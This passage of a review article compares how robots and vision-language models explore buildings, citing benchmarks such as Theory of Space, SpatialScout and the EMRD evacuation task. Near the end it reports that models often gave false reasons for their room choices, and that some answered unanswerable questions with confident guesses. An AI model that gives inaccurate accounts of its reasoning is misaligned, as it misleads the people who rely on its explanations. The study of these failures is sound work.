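| Occupancy Anticipation | 53.6% | 60.3% | 39.9% |
| Frontier exploration | 56.8% | 61.6% | 46.2% |
| GLEAM | 66.5% | 76.0% | 47.0% |

GLEAM's overall lead comes almost entirely from the synthetic scenes. On real scans, its coverage was less than one percentage point higher than that of frontier exploration. Only 96 of its training scenes were real scans, which may partly explain the small gap.

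Frontier exploration also did better than both older map-based methods. *Remember to be Curious* compared its agent with those two methods but not with frontier exploration. Its agent matched Occupancy Anticipation, but that doesn't prove that a curious agent explores as well as the best simple program. With accurate depth readings and positions, frontier exploration might have done better than either the agent or Occupancy Anticipation.

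GLEAM's 66.5% and the curious agent's 74.9% come from different tests, so they don't show which explores better. Active Neural SLAM's score depended heavily on the test. With a depth camera, it scored 79.9% in the Gibson buildings in *Remember to be Curious*, but only 37.7% on Chen and colleagues' real scans, which come from Gibson and Matterport3D. The tests differed in their buildings, training scenes, coverage measures and budgets. The budgets can't be converted, because 50 trips to destinations of varying distance don't correspond to any fixed number of 25 cm steps.

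*Remember to be Curious* gives similar reasons for leaving GLEAM out. It says GLEAM needs panoramic images, moves differently and relies on a planner that ignores collisions. The first reason is questionable, because Chen and colleagues describe GLEAM's camera as having a 90-degree field of view. The two systems do move differently, and a fair comparison would require adapting one of them.

Chen and colleagues also tested what made GLEAM effective. Coverage fell from 66.5% to 48.9% when the policy could choose only nearby destinations, and to 56.1% when every training run began at a fixed position instead of a random one. The number of training scenes mattered less, as going from 32 to 1,024 added 8.6 points, or less than 2 points per doubling. This fits the 2020 comparison, in which agents did well after training in only 10 buildings and improved slowly with more.

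### Curiosity on the road

Outdoors, an occupancy map can mislead a robot because open ground isn't always ground it can or may cross. Devarakonda, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *VANDERER*, tested curiosity on a simulated car with one forward-facing camera. The car used curiosity to choose its route while driving, and not as a reward during training:

1. A network trained on ordinary, collision-free drives proposes 20 short paths, and the program keeps the six that differ most.
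2. A forward model predicts what the camera would see at the end of each path.
3. The program compares each predicted view with views from earlier in the drive. The less a prediction resembles the most similar earlier view, the higher the path's score.
4. The program adjusts the random input of the path-proposing network towards the inputs that gave the highest scores, and generates the path the car will follow.

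The program stores earlier views, so a street the car has already seen doesn't count as new when the car returns. This prevents false novelty, as the 3D reconstruction does indoors, but without needing depth readings. The program may confuse two streets that look alike.

Devarakonda and colleagues tested the car in five towns that weren't in its training data. The table shows the share of each town's roads that the car covered. NoMaD is an earlier method that generates paths from camera images without a curiosity score. "RND" uses the researchers' own network to propose paths but scores them with random network distillation.

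| Town | Roads | Frontier exploration | NoMaD | RND | VANDERER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 km | 61.8% | 82.9% | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| 1 | 2.7 km | 31.5% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 78.1% |
| 3 | 3.4 km | 24.1% | 44.0% | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| 5 | 4.4 km | 7.9% | 44.3% | 39.6% | 59.4% |
| 4 | 6.4 km | 13.8% | 38.4% | 45.6% | 50.5% |
| Average | | 27.8% | 53.7% | 53.0% | 61.0% |

VANDERER covered more than twice as much road as frontier exploration, even though frontier exploration had perfect depth readings and positions. But much of the difference comes from recognising where a car can drive. The frontier program's map didn't distinguish roads from other open ground, so the program sent the car towards gaps between buildings. A frontier program that recognised roads would be a stronger competitor.

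The comparison with the two camera-based methods is more informative about curiosity. On average, VANDERER covered 7 to 8 percentage points more than either, but the size of the gap is uncertain because there were only three runs per town. In the smallest town, NoMaD covered 15 points more than VANDERER. Most of the roads there form a single loop, and a car had time to drive several times their total length, so choosing a new direction probably mattered less than in a large town.

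A high score was impossible in the largest town because each run lasted 5,000 simulated seconds at a target speed of one metre per second. Even a perfect driver could have covered only about 5 of the 6.4 km of road.

The researchers also tried a simpler version of VANDERER that always took the path with the highest score. At junctions with two unexplored roads, it tended to switch between them instead of committing to one. Once it had explored every road at a junction, it could get caught in a loop. VANDERER chooses its path with some randomness, which helps it escape such loops.

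### When coverage is the wrong goal

An agent can cover a place well without achieving much there. One of the methods Kayal and colleagues tested rewards an agent for developing behaviours that are easy to tell apart. With coded observations, this agent covered the most cells in three of the four grid worlds but generally earned the lowest task reward. This may be partly because an agent no longer needs to wander once it has learned the way to the goal.

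Coverage also assumes that a place stays the same once the agent has seen it. In an occupied office, people move around and take things with them, so a complete record made in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon. *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) describes a robot built for such an office. The robot learns who owns which objects by watching people use them.

The robot's curiosity doesn't rely on a reward for prediction error. A vision-language model determines from the current room whether the robot should stay. If the robot should leave, the model uses a record of which rooms change often, when each last changed, and which ones the robot hasn't checked recently.

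Huber and colleagues compared this method with eight others in 15 simulated offices, nine with 6 rooms and six with 24. Each simulation covered three days, with a decision every five minutes. The table shows COOL and three of the alternatives. The first three columns of numbers are averages over all 15 offices. The last column covers only the 6-room offices, and its averages were calculated from the paper's individual results.

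| Method | Moves between rooms | Changes witnessed | Changes per move | Changes never noticed, 6-room offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the room not seen for longest | 182 | 66 | 0.36 | 10 |
| Visit all rooms in turn | 91 | 59 | 0.65 | 20 |
| COOL | 30 | 63 | 2.11 | 87 |
| Entropy, which mostly stays in one room | 14 | 72 | 5.15 | 308 |

COOL witnessed three to six times as many changes per move as the two patrols, mainly because it moved much less. It didn't witness many more changes overall. The entropy method would be better still if changes per move were the only goal, but it gathers almost no information about the rest of the building.

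This ratio leaves out an advantage of the patrols. A robot that returns to a room can notice that a laptop has disappeared, even if the robot was elsewhere when someone took it. The patrols therefore missed far fewer changes than COOL in the 6-room offices.

In another experiment, the researchers removed COOL's option to stay where it was and made the robot always go to the room with the highest score. The robot then moved 105 times instead of 30, but the number of changes it never noticed fell from 400 to 107 per office, averaged over all 15 offices. COOL's main contribution is therefore deciding when to move. Moving less often saves battery power and disturbs people less, but it is a poor tradeoff if missing a change has serious consequences.

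Huber and colleagues also ran COOL for 4.5 hours on a four-legged robot in a real office with four rooms. The robot spent more time in rooms where people were active, as intended. They didn't run a patrol in the same office, so they compared the methods only in simulation.

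## How well do vision-language models explore?

The strongest vision-language models of 2026 are better than a random walk at choosing where to look. But they often stop before finding every object, and they lose track of things they have already seen.

A curious agent seeks unfamiliar views because its training rewarded it for finding them. A general-purpose VLM has usually had no such reward, so any tendency to explore has to come from its training on text, images and other tasks, and from the prompt. In EMRD and most of the tests below, researchers tell the model in words what to find out and which actions it can take.

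Behavior learned in other training doesn't always suit exploration. *Failing to Explore* (2026) tested language models on interactive tasks with a limited number of tries. In one task, the model had to find the highest point of an unknown landscape by querying one point at a time. Models often settled on a local peak early and used most of their remaining tries close to it. Across all tasks and limits, simple programs that divided their tries between exploring and exploiting did better than the models. The tasks involved no camera or building, so the results are only indirect evidence about robots.

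### Exploring a building or being shown it

*Theory of Space*, the 2026 benchmark that scores information gain, compares how well a model does when it explores for itself and when it is given someone else's observations. Zhang and colleagues generated 100 buildings, each with three connected rooms. Each room is a six-by-six grid with four objects, each facing north, south, east or west.

Every building exists in a text version, which gives rough descriptions of the objects in view, and an image version. In the image version, the model sees a rendered picture, along with reference pictures that show the length of one grid unit and which side of each object is the front. The model has up to 20 steps and can:

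- go to an object in view
- turn by 90, 180 or 270 degrees
- look at the 90-degree view ahead
- query the exact coordinates of an object in view
- end the exploration

The model is prompted to build an accurate picture of the whole place efficiently. It is questioned only afterwards, for example about where one object lies relative to another or what it would see from a given position.

A model can answer wrongly because it never saw the evidence or because it misunderstood what it saw. To separate the two causes, Zhang and colleagues wrote two scripted agents and gave the models the observations these agents collected. In the image version, the agent turns around at each location until it has seen every object. In the text version, the agent chooses viewpoints that resolve as much ambiguity as possible.

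| Version | Model | Steps it took | Score, own exploration | Score, supplied observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | GPT-5.2 | 17.2 | 46.0% | 57.1% |
| Images | Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6 | 57.3% | 60.5% |
| Images | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.6 | 29.6% | 43.1% |
| Text | GPT-5.2 | 11.4 | 72.0% | 90.4% |
| Text | Gemini 3 Pro | 13.5 | 81.5% | 86.5% |
| Text | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 65.9% | 73.6% |

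All three models did worse when they explored for themselves. In the image version, the script covered everything in about 9 steps, while the models took about 14 or more and gained nothing from the extra steps. In the text version, GPT-5.2 scored 83.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 86.7% when given observations from the same systematic 9-step script, and both scores were higher than when the models explored for themselves.

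The gap widens in larger buildings. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 7.8 points lower when it explored for itself in two rooms and 12.3 points lower in four. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.5 points lower in two rooms and 4.7 points lower in four.

Zhang and colleagues call active exploration the bottleneck. Their claim fits GPT-5.2's results in the text version, where it beat the human average of 86.7% when it received the script's observations. The claim fits the image version less well. People who explored that version scored 96.4% after 9.8 steps, and GPT-5.2 would still be 39 points behind them with the script's observations, so most of its shortfall comes from how it interprets what it sees. The human figures are rough because only three people took part, in five buildings per version.

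### How the model's map gets worse

To find where the errors arise, Zhang and colleagues used the maps the models wrote at every step. One part of each map covered only the objects in view, and the other covered everything the model had seen so far.

In the image version, GPT-5.2 scored 72% for the positions of objects when it first saw them, but only 42% for positions in its final map. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 69% to 63%. Forgetting isn't the only cause of the drop, because objects that the model never found also lower the final score. A separate stability test isolates forgetting better. At each step, the researchers checked whether every object already on the map was placed at least as accurately as one step earlier. This was true in only 56% of the checks for GPT-5.2 and 62% for Gemini 3 Pro. The models often replaced a correct position with a wrong one while looking at something else.

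Given the correct map, both models answered about 95% of the questions correctly. But the maps they wrote may understate what they had retained, since they did slightly worse when they had to write out a map before answering.

The researchers also tested whether the models could tell where they hadn't looked. They showed each model an empty floor plan with several marked points and asked it to pick the ones it had not yet seen. The F1 score falls if the model misses an unseen point or picks one it has already seen. With images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 70% and GPT-5.2 scored 54%. This may help explain why GPT-5.2 tends to stop too soon, since a model that can't tell which areas it has missed has little basis for deciding to continue.

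### Belief inertia

After the first exploration, Zhang and colleagues moved or turned four objects and had the models explore again to find the changes. When the models worked from images, they often kept reporting the old arrangement even after seeing the new one, a tendency the researchers call belief inertia.

For an object that has moved, they calculate the pull towards its old position as

$$s = \cos\theta \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

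Here $b_{\text{old}}$ and $b_{\text{new}}$ are the positions the model gave before and after the second exploration, and $\theta$ is the angle between these two positions as seen from the object's true new position. The scale $\sigma$ is the model's typical error for objects that didn't move. Suppose a table moves four cells east and the model moves it only one cell on its map. Both answers lie due west of the table's new position, so $\cos\theta = 1$, and with $\sigma = 1$ the score is 0.61. If the model's errors were unrelated to the old position, they would point in all directions and the average score would be about zero.

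When an object has turned, the researchers record whether the model still gives its old direction. The first two columns of numbers in the table are F1 scores.

| Version | Model | Found which objects moved | Found which objects turned | Pull towards the old position | Still gave the old direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GPT-5.2 | 98% | 98% | 0.13 | 6% |
| Text | Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 8% |
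| Images | GPT-5.2 | 68% | 14% | 0.35 | 69% |
| Images | Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 24% | 0.14 | 51% |

The figures for direction probably reflect both inertia and errors in perception. The models were poor at recognising from an image which way an object faces, so a model that repeats its old answer may have misread the new image rather than failed to update its memory. The figures for position are better evidence of inertia, because the models located newly seen objects fairly well.

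The models were also slow to stop. In the image version, GPT-5.2 took 13.1 steps on average, 6.2 of them after it had seen the last changed object.

### Newer models and the limits of memory

The models in *Theory of Space* date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including several of the newer ones, and again separated exploring from reasoning. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) had earlier made a similar split for language models without visual input. It divides the reward an agent misses into an exploration gap, caused by what the agent failed to discover, and an exploitation gap, caused by poor use of what it did discover.

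The benchmark of Liu and colleagues uses photographs of 72 real indoor scenes. Each move takes the model to the photograph that best matches it. The model receives several questions at the start, about distances and directions between objects, and has 40 steps to gather the evidence. The researchers then ask the same model the same questions with photographs from a random walk of up to 40 steps, and again with photographs from an oracle's route, which shows all the necessary objects in the fewest steps. If $S$ is the score, two differences describe the model's exploration:

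$$\Delta_{\text{RW}} = S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{random}} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{O}} = S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{own}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{RW}}$ measures how much the model gains by choosing its own moves instead of moving at random, and $\Delta_{\text{O}}$ measures how much more it could gain from a perfect route.

| Model | Random walk | Own exploration | Oracle's route |
|---|---|---|---|
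| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.1% | 74.0% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.8% | 68.7% | 89.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59.2% | 61.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 61.4% | 55.1% | 86.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 54.0% | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.9% | 31.2% | 73.4% |

The comparison in which three of these models appear to explore worse than chance puts them at a disadvantage. A model receives all the photographs from the random walk at once, but when it explores for itself, it keeps only the first photograph, the eight most recent ones and a written record of its moves. When the researchers limited the random walk to the same recent photographs, the strongest models beat it by 12 to 26 points. These models had found the evidence but could no longer see it when they answered. The weaker models did no better than the random walk even with this limit.

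People who saw the oracle's photographs scored 82.5%, slightly below the best models on the same route. So, at least on these questions, the strongest models now have more trouble gathering and keeping evidence than reasoning about it. No model trained specifically for spatial reasoning scored more than one point higher with the oracle's photographs than with none.

The researchers made some questions unanswerable by removing every photograph of an object. A model could reply that the answer couldn't be determined, but Claude Opus 5.5 answered every unanswerable question. GPT-6.1 Terra correctly declined 84% of them, but also declined 39% of the questions it could have answered by exploring further. The overall score favours always answering, since a guess may be right and a refusal on an answerable question scores nothing. For someone who relies on the answers, a confident guess about an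 object the model never saw could be worse than no answer.

### Finding and locating every object

Questions test only parts of what a model has learned about a place. *SpatialScout* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *Theory of Space*, instead had models locate every object on a list. The benchmark has 80 simulated indoor scenes with 35 or 40 listed objects each. The model places and turns a virtual camera, takes up to 100 pictures, and submits the 3D coordinates of each object's centre. It has the camera's exact position. If it marks the same point in two pictures, a tool calculates where the two lines of sight meet.

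To score a position, the program puts a copy of the object's true bounding box there and compares it with the original:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{volume inside both boxes}}{\text{volume inside at least one box}}$$

For a box 60 cm wide, a sideways error of 20 cm gives an overlap of 50%, and an error of 60 cm gives zero. Objects without a submitted position also count as zero.

A follow-up paper, *SpatialScout-V2* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), used panoramic photographs of 100 real homes with 3,171 listed objects. The camera can move only between the points where someone took a photograph. The shares of objects with a submitted position are calculated from the papers' overlap scores.

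| Model | Overlap, simulated scenes | Positions submitted | Overlap, real homes | Positions submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.7% | 89% | 22.5% | almost 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.2% | about 80% | 15.5% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32.3% | 83% | 18.1% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.5% | 60% | 5.5% | 100% |

In the real homes, GPT-6 Astra located the objects it submitted about as well as Claude Opus 5.5 did, with average overlaps of 21.7% and 22.6%. GPT-6 Astra's overall score was much lower because it left out more than a quarter of the objects on the list. It had turns left to submit more, since no run used more than 100 of the 120 allowed.

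A complete list doesn't prove good exploration either. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash submitted a position for every object in the real homes, but three quarters of the positions didn't overlap with the object. In the simulated scenes, it took more pictures than GPT-6 Astra (40 on average, compared with 32), but its median error was 68 cm, compared with 7 cm for GPT-6 Astra.

The researchers examined 40 runs by four models in ten of the simulated scenes. They counted a run as successful if the model submitted at least 90% of the objects with an average position error of at most 20 cm. Only six runs succeeded. In 26 of the other 34, the model left out too many objects, and in 13 it ended the run with incomplete coverage and at least ten turns left. In 21, the model submitted a badly wrong position even though the lines of sight met almost exactly, probably because it had marked different objects, or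 different parts of one object, in the two pictures.

The two sets of scores don't show how much harder real photographs are, because the objects and the possible camera positions also changed. Neither benchmark tests whether a robot could reach a good viewpoint. In the simulated scenes, the model can move the camera to a new place without travelling there.

### Good answers without exploration

A model can sometimes answer a question about a building without looking, because homes tend to resemble each other. *Beyond the Destination* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this with EXPRESS-Bench, a set of 2,044 questions about scanned buildings. Each question comes with one of 777 routes, which is the shortest path from the agent's starting point to a place where it can see the answer.

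A VLM grades each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, written $\sigma$. It also gives a grounding score $\delta$, based on the last image the agent saw. This is 1 if the image is relevant and the answer describes it accurately, 0.5 if the image is relevant but the description is wrong, and 0 if the image has nothing to do with the question. The overall score for $N$ questions is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\sigma_i\,\delta_i}{5}$$

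A correct answer gets no credit if the agent ends up looking at the wrong thing. The path efficiency measure multiplies each answer's score by the length of the shortest route divided by the distance the agent travelled, or by 1 if the agent travelled less than the shortest route.

| Method | Correctness only | With grounding | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, no images | 59.2% | – | – |
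| Random exploration | 62.8% | 37.0% | 12.1% |
| Frontier exploration | 60.2% | 38.6% | 14.6% |
| Fine-EQA | 64.0% | 40.6% | 16.2% |
| People shown the route | 84.0% | – | – |

When scoring ignored grounding, a language model with no visual input came within five points of the best explorer. Accounting for grounding lowered every explorer's score by more than 20 points. The percentages overstate performance because the worst grade, 1, counts as 20%.

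Fine-EQA, the researchers' own method, uses VLMs to judge which areas are relevant to the question and when to stop, while a map-based planner moves the agent. It did best, but only by a small margin. The shortest route to the target averages 6.6 metres, and Fine-EQA's agent ended its runs an average of 6.4 metres from the target, hardly closer than where it began. An agent doesn't have to reach the target, because it can often see an object from a distance, but the low grounding scores suggest that it often missed the right view. The models used, such as GPT-4o-mini, are now old, but the gap between the two scores is a more lasting result because it shows that a correct answer is weak evidence of good exploration.

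### Training a VLM with a curiosity reward

GLANCE, the training method from *What You Think is What You See*, gives a VLM the reward that it normally lacks. It relies on the model to write down what it expects to happen:

1. The model describes what it sees, reasons about it, and predicts the result of its next action, for example that one cube will be on top of another.
2. It takes the action and receives the next image.
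3. A small network, the projector, converts the model's internal representation of the written prediction into a list of image features, $\hat{y}$.
4. An image encoder that changes only slowly during training computes the features of the real image, $y$.
5. The model earns a reward for the mismatch between the two.

$$r_t = \beta \left\lVert \frac{\hat{y}}{\lVert \hat{y} \rVert} - \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert} \right\rVert^2$$

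The weight $\beta$ is 0.1 for most tasks and 0.3 for finding objects indoors. At 0.5, curiosity distracted the model from its task.

The mismatch shrank too early in training because the projector quickly learned superficial matches between words and images. The researchers reset the projector to random values whenever the mismatch stopped changing. This deliberately creates a kind of false novelty by making familiar situations surprising again. The image encoder keeps what it has learned, which lets the model notice finer details after each reset. Models trained with these resets did better, especially late in training.

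The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, on five kinds of task: two grid puzzles, finding objects in simulated rooms, controlling a robot arm, and reproducing a drawing. They compared GLANCE with the same training without curiosity. With rewards only for completing the task and using the right format, GLANCE raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.80 and the success rate for finding objects from 79% to 81%. When training also included rewards from another model for good reasoning, GLANCE raised the average from 0.81 to 0.86 and the success rate for finding objects from 81% to 87%.

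The largest gain came with a different training algorithm, where success with the robot arm rose from 25% to 66%, but success at finding objects fell from 81% to 79%. The main results have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The results also measure task completion, not how much of a room the model covered. GLANCE shows that a curiosity reward can help a VLM learn, but not that the trained model will search an unfamiliar building more thoroughly.

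### Finding something and acting on it

An agent may find a solution and still not use it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models on software tasks by placing the complete solution where the models could easily find it. In a set of command-line tasks, the models came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. In another set, which used simulated apps, over 90% of runs showed the models a description of a command that returns the full solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7% of runs.

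The researchers attribute this to a lack of "environmental curiosity", the tendency to investigate something unexpected but relevant. One of the models, gpt-oss-120b, used the solution in 37% of command-line runs with a high reasoning setting, but only 11% with a low one. A model might also avoid a file named "solution" because opening it looks like cheating, so these rates may overstate how often models overlook ordinary discoveries.

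The study doesn't test embodied agents, so its percentages can't be applied to a robot in a building. But a robot could fail in the same way without lowering its coverage score, because an object counts as seen even if the robot ignores it when deciding what to do next.

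## How do vision-language models perform when they explore a building for hazards?

Most vision-language models miss a lot when they explore a building for hazards. In EMRD, the evacuation benchmark, only one of eleven models entered nearly every room both with and without a notepad. In a separate home-inspection test, every off-the-shelf model found less than a third of the hazards, while a person found 98%.

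### The evacuation task

La Malfa and colleagues first tested seven models in a single office, and later replaced this with a larger test that includes models from September 2026. The prompt tells the model to explore every room and check that nobody is left inside, and then to choose the safest room it has entered as a gathering point. It gives four criteria and says that none counts more than another:

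- hazards: whether anything in the room could put people at risk
- passage: whether the room is a corridor that should stay free
- access: how many doorways people must cross to reach it from the other rooms
- space: whether a group of people can stand there

The 16 buildings are four homes, four offices, four clinics and four schools, with floor areas from 63 to 275 square metres. Each room is the starting point once, for a total of 80 starts. Eight of the models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The other three, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, are closed. The researchers turned reasoning off for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and set it to low for Gemini 4 Argon, so the scores don't show these three models at their best.

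In the notepad condition, a program stores the map that the model writes. At each step, the model receives this map, a short text record of its last three steps, and the current image. Without the notepad, the model must write its map from memory, but the conversation keeps every earlier image and message. The benchmark has 5,552 runs, including repeats and the runs with darkness, smoke and motion noise.

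### Rooms and objects the models missed

The last column estimates how much of the building's contents the final map includes. It is the share of observable objects that the model saw clearly, multiplied by the share of those that it recorded correctly.

| Model | Notepad | Rooms entered | Objects seen | Seen objects in final map | All objects in final map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight average | yes | 52% | 39% | 55% | about 22% |
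| Open-weight average | no | 57% | 42% | 29% | about 12% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | yes | 98% | 80% | 90% | about 72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | no | 100% | 81% | 88% | about 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | yes | 74% | 57% | 77% | about 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | no | 95% | 78% | 43% | about 34% |
| GPT-6 Sol | yes | 70% | 59% | 64% | about 38% |
| GPT-6 Sol | no | 93% | 76% | 59% | about 45% |

With the notepad, the open-weight models reached every room in only 4% of their runs. In the rest, the robot ended its mission before entering every room, so it could have missed a person.

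Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol explored much less with the notepad. Each stopped early in 74% of runs with it, compared with 21% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 10% for GPT-6 Sol without it. The experiment doesn't show why, but a tidy written map might look complete, or the models might explore better when they can still see their earlier images. Although Claude Sonnet 5.5 saw more objects without the notepad, its final map included fewer of them.

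### Never recorded, or recorded and lost

A seen object can be missing from the final map because the model never wrote it down, or because it did and later left it out. La Malfa and colleagues separate the two causes in the runs without a notepad:

$$\text{map recall} = \text{share ever written down} \times \text{share of those kept}$$

Seven open-weight models ran both with and without the notepad. With it, they recorded 56% of the objects they saw. Without it, they wrote down about 41% at some point and kept about 70% of those, or 29% of the objects they saw. Writing down fewer objects accounts for 15 percentage points of the 27-point difference, and dropping objects they had written down accounts for the other 12.

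"Forgotten" here means that a model dropped an object from its map, even though the images were still in the conversation and no run exceeded the length limit. Gemini 4 Argon rarely did this. It recorded 91% of the objects it saw and kept 97% of those.

Models kept a smaller share of the objects they had written down when the building was larger. Open-weight models kept 65% in the schools and 75% to 76% elsewhere, while closed models kept 78% in the schools and 87% to 92% elsewhere. The schools account for much of this trend, which is not statistically significant among the other 12 buildings.

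Many map entries were wrong. With the notepad, more than half of the open-weight models' entries were false on average. These models also placed objects badly, with a typical position error of 4.1 metres. Seven of the eight would have been more accurate if they had recorded the robot's own position whenever they first saw an object. The closed models' average error was 1.2 metres, and Gemini 4 Argon's was 0.56 metres.

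### Why a better explorer can seem to choose worse

The criteria are not ranked by importance, so a building can have more than one good answer. A choice counts as good if no other room the robot entered is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the rest.

This makes the task easier for a robot that has seen less. Suppose a building has five rooms, and room A is the best. One robot enters only B and C, and B is the better of the two, so a random choice between them is right half the time. Another robot enters all five rooms, so a random choice is right only a fifth of the time. If the first robot picks B in 70% of its runs and the second picks A in 60%, the first scores higher. But it beats chance by only 20 percentage points, compared with 40 for the second, and it never picks A, the best room.

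La Malfa and colleagues therefore compare each model with a random choice among the rooms it entered. These are the results with the notepad:

| Model | Rooms entered | Good choices | Random choice | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed average | 81% | 64% | 49% | +15 |
| Open-weight average | 52% | 75% | 66% | +9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98% | 74% | 42% | +32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 64% | 51% | +13 |
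| GPT-6 Sol | 70% | 55% | 53% | +2 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 51% | 80% | 67% | +13 |
| Mistral Small | 41% | 72% | 76% | −4 |

Qwen3-VL 235B has a higher raw score than Gemini 4 Argon, although it entered about half as many rooms. When the researchers compared the chosen room with every room in the building, Gemini 4 Argon still scored 74% and Qwen3-VL 235B fell to 61%. With only 16 buildings, the figures are imprecise; Gemini 4 Argon's 74%, for example, has a margin of error of about 14 points.

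This measure can count a room with a hazard as a good choice if the room is larger or easier to reach than the others. Ranking hazards first changed the group averages by at most 4 points, so this rarely affected the result. A more serious limitation is that the comparison among entered rooms includes only hazards that the robot saw. If the robot enters a kitchen, misses the knives and sends people there, the knives don't count against its choice.

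### The effect of the starting room

Where the robot starts affects which rooms it can choose from. With the notepad, open-weight models entered 65% of the rooms next to the starting room and 24% of those two or more doorways away. The closed models entered 90% of the adjacent rooms and 68% of the farther ones.

The researchers then checked how often two runs from different starts in the same building chose the same room. The closed models agreed in 54% of cases with the notepad and 68% without it, compared with 21% to 22% for random choices. The open-weight models agreed in 30% and 36% of cases, which is not significantly better than chance. If two robots running the same open-weight model entered a building from different sides, they would usually send people to different rooms.

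The models didn't favour the starting room itself. The start affected their choice mainly by limiting which rooms they reached.

### Room names and stated reasons

A model might choose a living room because it saw open floor and no hazards there, or because living rooms are usually like that. To find out which, La Malfa and colleagues took the last prompt of each notepad run, swapped two room names in it, and asked the model to choose again. If the model had chosen the living room, for example, that room became "Bedroom" and a bedroom became "LivingRoom". The listed objects, the doorways and the image stayed the same.

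Open-weight models moved to the room that now had the chosen name in 33% of cases, and closed models in 22%. When the prompt was repeated unchanged, they switched to that room in only 9% and 5% of cases, respectively. Qwen3-VL 235B was the most affected model overall (41%, compared with 1% for the unchanged prompt), and GPT-6 Sol was the most affected closed model (35%, compared with 4%). Gemini 4 Argon switched to that room in 5% of cases with either prompt.

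Relying on a room's name can be reasonable, because the model chose the name after seeing the room, and the name may reflect evidence missing from an incomplete object list. The swap also changed the names in the model's recent reasoning, which may have made the swapped names more convincing. But relying on names is risky when a room's contents don't match its type, for instance if someone has stored gas cylinders in a meeting room.

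Objects also had some influence on the models' choices. When every room was labelled "Other", open-weight models kept their original choice in 65% of cases and closed models in 73%, compared with 75% and 77% for the unchanged prompt. When the models received room names and doorways but no objects or images, they made the original choice in 60% to 62% of cases.

The reasons the models gave were often false. A program checked their claims about objects, hazards, room types, doorways and size against the robot's observations and the building's layout. When the models had the notepad, 23% to 40% of the checkable claims were false, depending on the model. In a sample of 200 claims, the program's verdict matched a human checker's 94% of the time, and the program never marked a false claim as true.

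Gemini 4 Argon explored best but gave the least accurate reasons for its choices, possibly because it had more rooms to compare and so more chances to make a false claim about size or access. Whatever the cause, a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the model chose well.

### Darkness, smoke and motion noise

La Malfa and colleagues repeated the task under three kinds of stress. They included the notepad each time so that forgetting could not explain worse results.

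- Darkness reduces the light from about 400 lux, normal for an office, to 4 or 1 lux. The lower level matches the minimum that safety codes require for emergency lighting. The simulated camera brightens the image, which makes it grainy.
- Smoke reduces visibility to 10, 5 or 2.5 metres. The first two are standard limits for safe human evacuation in large spaces and small rooms.
- Motion noise makes the robot move and turn inaccurately, and its estimate of its own position drifts. The errors follow measurements from a real robot, and a stronger version doubles them.

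In the smoke model, visibility $V$ is the distance at which an object retains 5% of its contrast. At distance $d$, it retains

$$c = 0.05^{\,d/V}$$

With a visibility of 2.5 metres, an object one metre away retains 30% of its contrast, and one five metres away retains 0.25%. With a visibility of 10 metres, the object at five metres would retain 22%. The simulated smoke is denser near the ceiling.

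The table shows the change from normal conditions at the strongest level of each stress, with open-weight models before closed models. The last column shows the change in how far the models' choices beat a random choice.

| Stress | Objects seen, in points | Seen objects recorded, in points | Position error | Lead over random choice, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness, 1 lux | −7 / −12 | −28 / −31 | −0.15 m / +0.02 m | −7 / −1 |
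| Smoke, 2.5 m | −25 / −39 | −16 / −14 | −1.52 m / −0.36 m | −9 / −10 |
| Strong motion noise | +4 / +1 | −2 / −1 | +0.28 m / +0.23 m | +2 / 0 |

Darkness mainly affected the map. Most objects still passed the visibility test, but the models often failed to record them correctly. The models may have had trouble recognizing the objects rather than recording them, because an object can pass the test in a dark, grainy image and still be hard to identify.

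Dense smoke mainly reduced how many objects the robot saw, to about 14% with open-weight models and about 26% with closed ones. Position errors fell, probably because the robot could make out only nearby objects, which are easier to locate. Lighter smoke had much less effect. At a visibility of 10 metres, object coverage fell by at most one percentage point, and at 5 metres it fell by 8 points for open-weight models and 14 for closed ones.

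Motion noise had little effect on exploration, probably because the simulator, not the model, steers the robot to each target. But it made the closed models' maps less accurate. Gemini 4 Argon's position error rose by 60%, though it was very small without the noise.

None of the stresses changed the choice among the entered rooms by a statistically significant amount. For dense smoke, there are several reasons not to take this as a sign of safety:

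- The score ignores rooms the robot never entered. In dense smoke, agents reached the safest rooms less often and so could not choose them.
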